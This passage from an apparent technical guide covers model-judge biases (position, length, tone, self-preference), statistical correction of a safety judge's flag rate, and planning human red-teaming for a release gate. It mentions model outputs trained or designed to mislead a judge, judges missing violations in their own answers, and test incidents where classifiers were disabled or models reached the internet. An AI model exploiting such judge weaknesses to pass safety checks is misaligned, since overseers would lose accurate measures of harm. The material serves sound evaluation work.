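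Developers who want cheaper judging may consider typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Lukassen and colleagues found that a typical 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much per verdict. But all eight decision models they tested had a position bias of up to 24 points, despite a prompt to ignore the order.

### Length

Longer answers tend to get better marks. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight and 0.59 points on the five-point scale. The comparison controlled for which model wrote the answer, but longer answers may also be more complete. If length caused the whole effect, a version of B that wrote 30% more than A would gain about 0.2 points without being any better.

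Researchers separate the effect of length from that of content by adding words that contribute nothing. Lukassen and colleagues used padding written by GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answers, as the early literature would predict, but the 2026 judges penalized them. When the padding was on the better answer, all five changed their verdicts often enough to count as biased, which meant at least 5 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, after allowing for sampling error. A current judge may therefore choose a worse answer because it is shorter.

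Judges also differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used some pairs in which one answer had been padded with filler and others in which one had been cut short. Most judges preferred the longer answer overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter. Claude and GPT-4o marked filler down but still rewarded more complete answers, as a judge used in a release gate should.

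In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced Length-Controlled AlpacaEval, a version of a public leaderboard that estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as its opponent's. This correction suited judges that favored longer answers. If the company's judge penalizes padding, B might be gaining from short answers, so the company would have to estimate the effect of length again before correcting for it.

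### Tone, formatting and citations

The 2026 judges reacted to emotional tone and to cited sources about as strongly as the older ones. To test tone, Lukassen and colleagues started with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and rewrote one at a time to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. The change in tone biased both the language-model judges and the decision models. For a typical decision model, rewriting the clearer answer cut the share of correct verdicts from 99% to 42%.

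Part of that fall may be justified, because the better answer was better for being clearer, and an angry or tearful rewrite may be less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which suggests that the rewrites differed in more than tone. A confident tone, which is more common in chat assistants, may have a different effect.

To test the effect of citations, the researchers added invented sources to one of the two answers. A typical decision model was right 66% of the time without them, 81% when they were added to the worse answer, and 41% when they were added to the better one. These models apparently marked answers down for the citations, whereas earlier research had found that fake references made judges rate answers more favourably. Some of the invented sources were implausible, so the lower ratings may be partly justified, and a fair test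 would need real sources.

Both effects matter if B has a different style from A. If training made B warmer, or taught it to cite sources, the judge may mark it down for that alone, which could block the release of a good model. Formatting could work in B's favour. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, which found that rich formatting and fake references swayed people as well as models. Human labels may share this bias, so a judge that agrees closely with them could still be wrong.

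Other cues now influence judges much less than they once did. None of the 2026 language-model judges clearly favoured an answer because it was said to come from a famous model or to be the one most people preferred.

### The judging prompt

Changing a model judge's instructions can change its verdicts. For 100 questions, Ansari and colleagues removed the five medical criteria from the prompt and asked only for a ranking by overall quality. The rankings from the two prompts put any two answers in the same order 91.5% of the time. All eight answers were in the same order only 16.1% of the time, mostly because answers of similar quality changed places.

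For decision models, reformatting the same text changed about 5% of verdicts. On 1,000 items, that would be about 50 verdicts per model, while the whole difference between A and B came from ten items. Most of the changes cancel out if they affect A and B alike, but nobody can assume that they do.

Revising the judging prompt after seeing B fail is therefore much the same as changing the margin after seeing the result. The written rule should include the full prompt, the exact version of the judge and the number of times the judge will grade each answer. The number of gradings matters because, even with an identical prompt, the 2026 judges repeated only 91% to 98% of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions.

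### Does a judge favour its own answers, or are they better?

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reported that model judges agreed well with people but were biased by the position and length of answers and tended to favour their own outputs. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own text also preferred it more.

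A strong model should often choose its own answers when judging, because they are often better. The rate at which it chooses them is therefore not enough to distinguish favouritism from good judgement. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also warns developers against assuming that a capable judge must be objective. Researchers have tried three ways to separate favouritism from good judgement.

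One is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers, with names hidden and the order shuffled. For each answer, the researchers calculated

average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the result is 2. The quality of the answer cancels out because all the judges rank the same text. The table compares this measure with the simple win rate for five of the judges.

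| Judge | Share of rivals it ranked below its own answer | Places higher than the other judges put that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the panel did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was smaller, at about 0.6 places, in simulated consultations between a doctor and a patient. Claude Opus 5 looks extremely biased by win rate and the Qwen models much less so, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus 5 first, by a wide margin, and the Qwen models last.

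Hiding the names of the writers from the judges does little to guard against the bias. When the researchers showed the judges who had written each answer, the bias fell by about 8%. The judges seem to respond to something in the text, such as its style or reasoning.

This method shows that a judge rates its own answers higher than the other judges do, but not which ratings are right. It seems unlikely that all eight models are right about their own answers and the other judges wrong. Each model may write and grade by the same criteria, which differ from those of the other models. Physicians' ratings could help settle this, but their review was still incomplete when the paper appeared.

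Another approach is to use answers that a program can check. Pombal and colleagues asked 12 models whether programs written to solve coding problems would pass each test, then looked only at the tests the programs had failed. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly say a program would pass when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time, so this ratio compares rare errors.

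A strong programmer's mistakes may also be subtler and harder to catch. The researchers therefore grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges had graded them correctly. Within three of these groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15. The ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 6 before grouping to about 1.1 among the programs that were hardest to judge. Difficulty therefore explained much of the apparent favouritism in some cases but little of it in others.

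Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) made the strictest comparison in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge still chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from a different model that had also lost to the same rival, and measured how often the judge chose that answer. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

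Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained, and about half of the earlier experiments lost their statistical significance. The researchers also reran the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues. On one set of news articles, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average probability of 49%, but gave other models' inferior summaries about 18 percentage points more, so it showed no preference for its own.

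Larger models often retained more of the effect after the comparison. On MMLU, the knowledge test, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers with 62% probability, and 19 points of that remained. All the judges in this study are old by 2026 standards, so the 10.4% may not apply to current ones. Applying the same control to models such as GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better test than either study alone.

The evidence supports the view that model judges favor their own answers, but much less than simple win rates suggest, and the size of the bias varies a lot between judges. For a release gate, the cause of the bias matters less than whether the judge treats the candidate, B, and the model it is compared with, A, alike. Pombal and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, after allowing for its overall strictness. If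 B had a similar bias and judged the comparison, a true drop of 1 point would look like a lead of 3. If A were the judge, the same bias would work against B and could block a good model.

### Relatives and shared training data

A judge may also favour models from its own family. Awuni and colleagues studied this without letting any judge grade its own outputs. Their simplest measure was how much more a judge supported its own family than other families, but this mostly tracked the quality of the family's answers (correlation 0.95). Qwen seemed very biased because its answers were the best, while Yi, the weakest family, seemed almost fair.

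The researchers then compared how much support different judges gave the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0% of the support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the others. All four families got a lift from their own judge, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points and averaging 6.7. Adding human verdicts on 248 pairs to the analysis did not reduce the effect, although the annotators often disagreed with each other.

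Judges may prefer text from their own model family partly because it is more familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, and judges assigned higher probabilities to text from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because judges might also assign higher probabilities to good writing.

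If the invented company used a judge from its own model family, the judge might raise the scores of both A and B. The comparison between them would still be roughly fair if the judge were equally closely related to both. But the bias would affect the check against the fixed limit on harmful requests, because a judge that is too lenient with both models will undercount B's violations.

A judge can also be related to a model through training data. Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour models trained on data the judge produced, even if a different company built them. Li and colleagues demonstrated it in *Preference Leakage* (2025), as cited by Pombal and colleagues. In image captioning, Koyama and colleagues found that some related models favoured one another, and they suspect that shared components and overlapping training material are the cause.

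Suppose the company trained B, but not A, on thousands of answers written by the model that now serves as the judge. B may have learned to answer as the judge does, which could raise its score without any benefit to users. This resembles training on imitations of the golden items, but a search for leaked items would not find it. The company would need a record of which models wrote or selected B's training data so that it can choose a different judge.

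### Questions the judge cannot answer

Roytburg and colleagues also had Gemma 2 9B judge answers to 106 mathematics problems that it had failed itself. It gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 41% when the alternative was correct, and gave other models' wrong answers about 42%. A good judge would have given both close to zero. Gemma was lenient towards wrong answers whoever wrote them, apparently because it could not tell which answer was right.

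This is awkward for a release gate because the candidate may be more capable than the judge. Suppose model A makes simple mistakes that the judge catches, while model B makes fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot. The judge will miss more of B's mistakes than A's, so B's lead will look larger than it is. If the judge also rejects correct answers that it can't follow, B's lead can instead look too small. A reference answer should help with questions that have a definite solution, but it is less useful for advice or conversation, where two good replies may have little in common.

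Judges can also give high marks when they lack the information they need. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) asked 26 models to grade answers to questions about images, then removed both the question and the image. A judge should then give the minimum score, since it can't check the answer. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its scores by 99% of the possible amount and Claude Opus 4.5 by 92%, but GPT-5.1 lowered them by only 20%. Nearly all the models reacted when the question was replaced by an unrelated one, but many hardly reacted to an unrelated image. When the image was unrelated, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 30% of the possible amount, compared with 96% for Claude Opus 4.5.

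The company could run the same test on its own judge by deleting the user's message from some items. If the marks barely change, the judge is grading how the answer reads rather than whether it answers the user.

### Judges that look for violations

Violations are rare, so a safety judge that never flags anything will still agree with people most of the time. The company therefore needs to measure sensitivity and specificity as well as the rate of agreement. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged. A judge that never flags anything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%.

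Research on self-preference suggests that some judges miss violations more often in their own answers. On HealthBench, GPT-5 overlooked failed criteria in its own answers 1.54 times as often as in those of unrelated models. Pombal and colleagues had no human verdicts for this comparison, so they used a majority vote of five other models. Some models were harder on their own answers, including Llama 4 Maverick, with a ratio of 0.71.

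A ratio like GPT-5's could determine whether B passes its second gate, which allows at most 12 violations on 1,000 items. If B actually commits 17 violations and an unrelated judge misses 20% of them, that judge would flag between 13 and 14 on average, and B would usually fail. If B judged itself and missed its own violations 1.54 times as often as the unrelated judge, it would flag about 12 on average and pass about 64% of the time. These estimates assume that the judge never flags an acceptable answer.

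Self-preference also varies with the type of criterion. Pombal and colleagues found it stronger on negative criteria, which describe something the answer should not do, and on criteria about communication and referring people to emergency care, than on criteria about accuracy and following instructions. This is a problem for a release gate because "gives information about methods" is a negative criterion and "directs the user to emergency help" concerns a referral. A judge that does well on everyday questions may therefore be less reliable on the cases where mistakes are most harmful.

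A judge can also miss a violation because it lacks subject knowledge. Without rough knowledge of what makes a weapon work, it may pass correct, dangerous instructions because they look harmless, or flag useless ones because they sound alarming. Outputs can also mislead a judge, either because someone designed them to or because training rewarded the model for high scores from that judge.

At the fourth gate, missed violations are especially hard to discover because people check only the answers the judge flags. If B encourages suicide once in 300 attempts and the judge misses 20% of such answers, B has a one-in-five chance of appearing to have a clean record.

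## Checking and correcting a model judge before it can block a release

A judge that misses two violations in five can make a model look much safer than it is. The company can still use such a judge if it knows how often the judge errs, because it can then work back from the number of flags to the number of violations. For the harmful-requests gate, the procedure is:

1. Have trained people label a sample of responses as violations or acceptable, without seeing the judge's verdicts.
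2. Run the judge on the same responses, with the exact version and prompt planned for the gate. Calculate its sensitivity and specificity.
3. Do this separately for each type of content, such as self-harm, weapons and fraud.
4. Run the judge on all of B's responses, correct the flagged rate and calculate an interval.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge, its prompt or the kind of response changes.

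If 3% of responses are violations, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 30, so the company will usually add violations from older models and past incidents. If it finds these by labelling only responses that the judge has flagged, the judge's sensitivity will come out as 100% however many violations it misses, because the sample includes only the ones it caught.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company also needs separate labels for choosing the judge. Otherwise the chosen judge's accuracy will probably look too high, as a model's score does when it is picked as the best of several versions.

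### Why overall agreement misleads

Suppose 3.2% of B's responses are violations. A judge with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 99.5% would agree with people on 98.2% of responses, only 1.4 percentage points more than a judge that never flags anything.

High agreement also puts only a loose limit on the error in the score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 98% agreement can still put a model's score off by 2 points, because its mistakes may all raise the score or all lower it. If they raise one model's score and lower another's, the difference between the two scores can be off by 4 points. Without further assumptions, a developer that wants to rank models 2 points apart needs agreement above 99% on each of them.

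A model judge can even reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the models under test get right everything the judge gets right. A model then disagrees with the judge only when it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions in the MMLU knowledge test correctly. When its answers served as the reference, the order of the ten leading models changed substantially.

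### Correcting the flagged rate

A judge's flags consist of violations it catches and acceptable responses it flags by mistake. If *v* is the true violation rate, then on average

flagged rate = *v* × sensitivity + (1 − *v*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. The paper defines sensitivity for correct answers instead of violations, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change the result. The formula works only if the judge flags a larger share of violations than of acceptable responses. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

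B would fail the 2% limit used earlier on its raw score, so suppose that the limit is 3%. The judge flags 24 of B's 1,000 responses, or 2.4%. In the labelled sample, it flagged 60 of 100 violations and 2 of 400 acceptable responses, so its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity 0.995. The corrected rate is

(0.024 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.019 / 0.595 ≈ 3.2%.

About 5 of the 24 flags are false alarms, and the other 19 are real violations. Since the judge catches only 60% of violations, there are probably about 32 in all, including 13 that it missed.

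The uncertainty comes from B's responses and from both parts of the labelled sample. If *f* is the flagged rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the standard error is approximately

√[ *f*(1 − *f*)/1,000 + (1 − *v*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/400 + *v*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/100 ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This comes to 1.03 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.2% to 5.2%. The version that Lee and colleagues recommend for small samples gives 0.9% to 5.4%. A company that only compared 2.4% with the limit would release B. The corrected estimate is slightly over the limit, but the interval includes rates well below and well above it, so the test doesn't establish whether B is within the limit.

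The corrected rate depends heavily on a few labels. It would be 2.4% if the judge had wrongly flagged four of the 400 acceptable responses instead of two, and 4.0% if it had flagged none.

Leaving out the correction is worse. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. At all but a few accuracy levels, the usual 95% interval around the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

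### Different content, different error rates

An average sensitivity can hide a type of violation that the judge often misses. Suppose the 100 labelled violations include 50 about self-harm, of which the judge caught 20, and 50 about weapons, of which it caught 40. Its average sensitivity is 60%. If B produces 40 violations in 1,000 responses, all about self-harm, the judge will catch about 16 and raise about 5 false alarms. Correcting with the average sensitivity gives a violation rate of 2.7%, which is under the limit, although the true rate is 4%.

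*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore includes a version of its method that allows the judge's error rates to differ between groups of responses. Such methods need enough labels in each group. With 50 labelled violations and a measured sensitivity of 40%, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 54%.

The ordinary-quality gate needs a correction too. A judge with the same error rates on A and B shrinks the measured difference between them. If it fails 80% of the answers that deserve to fail and 10% of those that deserve to pass, the measured difference will be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 times the true one. If the 1-point drop in the earlier comparison came from this judge, the best estimate of the true drop would be 1.4 points, and the lower bound would move from −2.7 to −3.9, even before allowing for uncertainty about the judge. Without the correction,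 it would therefore be easier for B to pass its 2-point margin.

### Which extra labels narrow the interval

The table shows how the interval for B would change if the estimated rates stayed the same.

| What the company adds | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% to 5.2% | 4.0 |
| 400 labelled violations | 1.2% to 5.2% | 3.9 |
| 400 labelled acceptable responses | 1.3% to 5.0% | 3.7 |
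| 9,000 new requests, graded only by the judge | 1.9% to 4.5% | 2.7 |
| The 9,000 requests and 400 acceptable responses | 2.1% to 4.3% | 2.1 |

Labelling acceptable responses helps more than labelling violations, even though the judge's specificity looks almost perfect. Nearly all of B's responses are acceptable, so a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects many of them. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for splitting a labelling budget between the two. For B, the rule gives about 4.5 acceptable responses per violation, so the company's split of 400 acceptable responses and 100 violations was already close to the best one.

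Having the judge grade responses to new requests reduces the variance most, and it needs no human labels. Grading repeated answers to the original 1,000 requests is not a substitute. Once the judge has graded responses to 10,000 requests, about 70% of the remaining variance comes from the estimate of the judge's specificity, and labelling acceptable responses becomes the best use of the annotators' time.

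Feng and colleagues instead calculate the maximum number of flags a model can have and still pass. Their method adjusts the threshold for the judge's errors and for the uncertainty about them, so that a model at or above the limit has only about a 5% chance of passing. For B, the 3% limit becomes a threshold of about 1.3%, or at most 12 flags in 1,000. With a perfect judge, the maximum would be about 20. If the company knew this judge's error rates exactly, the maximum would be 15, so the uncertainty from the small labelled sample lowers it by three.

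In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety, the method kept false passes near 5%. The figure of 12 is rough because the method relies on an approximation that becomes less accurate when failures are rare, and because the company saw only two false alarms. The company should work out the threshold before testing B, as it would with a power calculation.

### Combining random labels with judge verdicts

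Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The company labels a random sample of B's own responses, measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate there, and adds this difference to the judge's rate on a much larger set:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

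Suppose people label 1,000 random responses and find 32 violations, while the judge flags 24 of the same 1,000. The judge's rate is then 0.8 percentage points below the human rate. If the judge flags 2.4% of another 10,000 responses, adding the 0.8 points gives an estimate of 3.2%. The 95% interval is about ±0.9 points, compared with ±1.1 from the 1,000 human labels alone.

When the judge agrees poorly with people, this formula can give a less precise estimate than human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts. With the best weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone. In this example, the interval narrows slightly further, to ±0.8. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) applies the method separately to each type of content and reports considerably narrower intervals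 than a single overall correction gives.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample that resembles B's responses. The earlier sample of 100 violations and 400 acceptable responses contains too many violations. People found violations in 20% of it and the judge flagged 12.4%, so the formula would add 7.6 points to the judge's rate for B and put B's violation rate at 10%. The sensitivity and specificity formula can use such a sample, provided the judge makes the same kinds of errors on it as on B. Most versions of prediction-powered inference also assume that earlier results don't influence which responses people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) is one of several recent papers that relax this assumption.

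For a gate of B's size, the company could choose more carefully which responses people label, having them check all 24 flags and a random 300 of the 976 unflagged responses. If they confirm 19 of the flags and find 4 missed violations, the judge probably missed about 13 in total (4/300 × 976), so the estimate is again 3.2%. The interval is roughly 1.7% to 4.7%, narrower than before, with 324 labels instead of 500. This design also uses only B's responses, so the company doesn't have to assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on B as on older models.

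### How much labelling a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts it produces. Release candidates are often at least as accurate as the judge, so this limit applies to them.

The possible saving depends on the correlation *ρ* between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Unlimited judge verdicts are worth multiplying the number of human labels by at most

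1 / (1 − *ρ*²).

To see where the factor of two comes from, suppose a model fails 100 of 1,000 questions and the judge makes 100 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. At best, the judge catches all 100 failures and its mistakes are all false alarms, so it fails 200 answers, half of them wrongly. The squared correlation is then 0.44, and adding the judge's verdicts is equivalent to having 1.8 times as many labels. The factor approaches 2 as failures become rarer, and it is lower if the judge misses some of the failures. Whenever a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures, at least half of its "fail" verdicts must be wrong.

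Per 1,000 responses, the company's judge makes about 18 mistakes and B commits 32 violations. The judge is more accurate than B in this sense, so the limit doesn't strictly apply, but the judge still reduces labelling by a factor of only about 1.85. It saves less labelling when the model is safer. If B's true violation rate were 0.5%, the judge would make about seven mistakes for every five violations, and the factor would fall to 1.3.

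In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of conversations with human preferences, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since 2024, but so have the models they grade, and the mathematical limit still applies.

Later results are consistent with this. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues compared spending a labelling budget on estimating a judge's error rates with spending the same budget on estimating the model's win rate directly. Direct labelling was more precise for all seven judges, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close as a judge. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, even GPT-4.1 mini beat direct labelling. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when a judge helps to certify a model. To meet this condition for a model with a true violation rate of 2% and a limit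 of 3%, a judge with the company's specificity would need a sensitivity of about 80%, if the labelled responses were a random sample.

Human preferences in open conversation are especially hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If people and the judge each chose each side half the time, adding unlimited verdicts from such a judge to a set of human labels would improve the precision of an estimate of human preferences only about as much as collecting 15% more human labels.

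A company could reduce labelling further by reusing one labelled sample for several candidates, but it would then have to assume that the judge makes mistakes equally often on each. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts replacing human ratings where the quality is well defined and mistakes have limited consequences, but keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health. That division suits B's gates, where a judge could grade most everyday answers but experts would need to keep labelling the harmful ones.

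### What remedies for bias achieve

Besides correcting scores after the judge has finished, a developer can try to improve the judge itself. *Judging the Judges* tested several remedies on five models, using 400 comparisons from MT-Bench and 200 from LLMBar. In the LLMBar comparisons, one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Reasoning step by step before the verdict was the safest remedy across both tests, while swapping the order of the answers helped on one and hurt on the other. The table shows the change in agreement with the reference verdicts, in percentage points.

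| Remedy | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Score five criteria before choosing | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Reason step by step before choosing | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0 to +13.0 |
| All three together | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

Order swapping hurts on LLMBar because it turns some correct verdicts into ties when one answer is better. On MT-Bench, people had called 24% of the pairs ties, while four of the five judges originally called only 3% or 4% ties, so adding ties could raise agreement. A developer should check whether its own labels contain many ties before it adopts order swapping.

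The combined method raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.5% to 71.0%. Both gains remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The method barely changed the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and on LLMBar it lowered Llama 3.3 70B from 66.5% to 53.5%. These figures are a reason to test remedies on the company's own judge, but they are a poor basis for choosing which judge to buy, because the study has a single author and its judges date from 2025 or earlier.

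The paper also found that four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the judges' preference, but much of it remained. The paper recommends giving both answers the same formatting before judging, which would help the company if B uses more bullet points than A.

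Panels of several judges have a mixed record. *Judging the Judges* cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which diverse panels were more reliable, and a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which more judges could amplify some biases. If three independent judges each catch 60% of violations with 99.5% specificity, a majority vote catches only 65% of violations. Flagging a response when any judge flags it catches 94%, but lowers specificity to 98.5%. That trade-off suits the fourth gate, where people check every flag anyway. Real judges miss some of the same violations, so the gain will be smaller.

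*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a different approach, multicalibration. A judge is calibrated if, for example, people agree with it 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Multicalibration requires this within many groups of comparisons at once, such as those where the longer answer comes first. The paper's method, CaLLM, uses human labels to train a program to predict when the judge is too confident or not confident enough, based on the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the two answers. The program then adjusts the confidence without retraining the judge.

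On five datasets, with Meta's Muse Glimmer as the judge, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. Existing methods achieved reductions of at most 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. CaLLM did better when the researchers specified which groups to look for, so a company should supply the biases it already knows about.

CaLLM needs a lot of labelled data to work well. The remaining position error was 2.8% on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons, but 13.4% on MT-Bench, which has 709. CaLLM also handles only choices between two answers, so the published method doesn't fit B's pass-or-fail gates. The largest dataset contains safety-related prompts, but its reference labels mark the more helpful answer, so the gain there doesn't show that CaLLM finds more violations.

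The company still has to apply the correction after any of these remedies, because each one creates a new judge. It has to measure that judge's sensitivity and specificity before using it.

### When the judge changes

A judge can change without the company deciding to change it. Model providers offer names that point to whichever version is current, and *Judging the Judges* acknowledges that some of its judges ran under such names. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned that scores for single answers are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. This warning applies to the harmful-requests gate, which relies on verdicts about single answers.

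The company should request a dated version of the judge model where the provider offers one, and rerun the judge on its labelled responses before each release. Suppose the judge used to flag 60 of 100 labelled violations, and the new run misses 15 of those 60 but catches three that it used to miss. Its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 48%. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

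Without this check, the same model would appear to improve from 2.4% flagged to about 2.0%. Once the company finds a change, it has to re-estimate the judge's error rates and regrade both A and B.

### When the correction fails

The correction formula assumes that the judge misses violations and raises false alarms at the same rates on B as on the labelled sample. B can commit violations less often than the models in the sample without breaking this assumption, but the estimate will be wrong if B's violations are harder to recognise. If the judge catches only 40% of B's violations instead of 60%, the true rate behind the same 24 flags is 4.8%. If it catches 80%, the rate is 2.4%. The judge's error rates might differ on B because B writes longer answers, uses a new style or learned from text that the judge produced.

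Labeling more responses from older models can't reveal such a difference. The company has to label some of B's own responses, and it needs many of them to measure how well the judge catches B's violations, because violations are rare. At a rate of 3.2%, a random sample of 500 responses would contain about 16. If the judge caught 10 of them, its sensitivity on B could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%. The company could then tell if the judge had stopped working, but not if its sensitivity had declined moderately. When B differs noticeably from earlier models, it is safer to estimate B's violation rate directly, with the random sample or the 324 labels described above.

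Disputed human labels cause a different problem. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that someone has already resolved any disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave disputed safety labels to future work. Suppose experts still disagree about 20 of the 100 labelled violations after adjudication, and the judge flagged none of those 20. If the company counts them as violations, the judge's sensitivity is 60% and B's corrected rate is 3.2%. If it counts them as acceptable, the sensitivity is 75% and the rate is about 2.6%. Only the first rate is above the limit, so before looking at B's score, the company has to decide whether those 20 responses violate its policy.

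## Running human red-teaming so that its findings count

Correcting a judge's errors makes the score on a golden set more accurate, but the company also needs people to look for failures in B that no item in the set covers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the decisions a developer makes before red-teaming: which risks to test, who should test them, which version of the model the testers get, what instructions they follow and how they record their results.

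### The question and the testers

If the company just tells a team to break B, the team will report whatever its members are good at breaking. Starting with a claim that the testers could disprove works better. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI's models contains four such claims. One is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not get the models to subvert their developers' intentions. For B, a claim might be that no tester can get it to encourage suicide within an hour of conversation.

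Tests of specific claims miss problems that no one anticipated, so the company should also keep some hours for open exploration. OpenAI describes its outside laboratories' work as open-ended testing, in which each laboratory uses its own methods and reaches its own assessment. B's company might spend two-thirds of the hours on its four gates and let the testers choose how to use the rest.

The claims determine whom to recruit. B needs clinicians for conversations about self-harm, specialists who can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and speakers of the languages its users write in. It also needs people with no special knowledge who are good at getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Ahmad and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to disturbing material can harm testers, so the company should offer them support and let them decline topics.

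The red team's independence matters most when it finds nothing, because nobody can rerun the search and its value depends on how hard the testers tried. When they report a failure, others can reproduce it, so it hardly matters whether the tester was an employee who wanted B to launch. At a minimum, the people who built B's safeguards should not be the only ones who attack them.

### The version, the safeguards and the hours

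Outside testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training or safety work is complete. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. Early testing leaves time for repairs, but a failure found in a checkpoint may be gone from the candidate, and new ones may have appeared. The company should therefore retest every earlier finding on B and keep some of the testers' hours for the final version.

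The testers also need to know which safeguards are on. Suppose they get a violation in 30 of 50 tasks with B's filter off and in 3 of 50 with it on. The release decision concerns the result with the filter on, because the filter is part of the candidate. The result with it off shows how much the company is relying on the filter and what an attacker would gain by getting around it.

Turning safeguards off can put outsiders at risk. OpenAI described two incidents in outside cyber evaluations of its models in 2026. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the cyber classifiers, the filters that screen for hacking requests. In the other, the testing firm Irregular had meant to keep its test offline, but a misconfiguration let the models reach the public internet. Before testing starts, someone should check what the environment actually permits.

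Time before release is often short. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collects dates from published reports:

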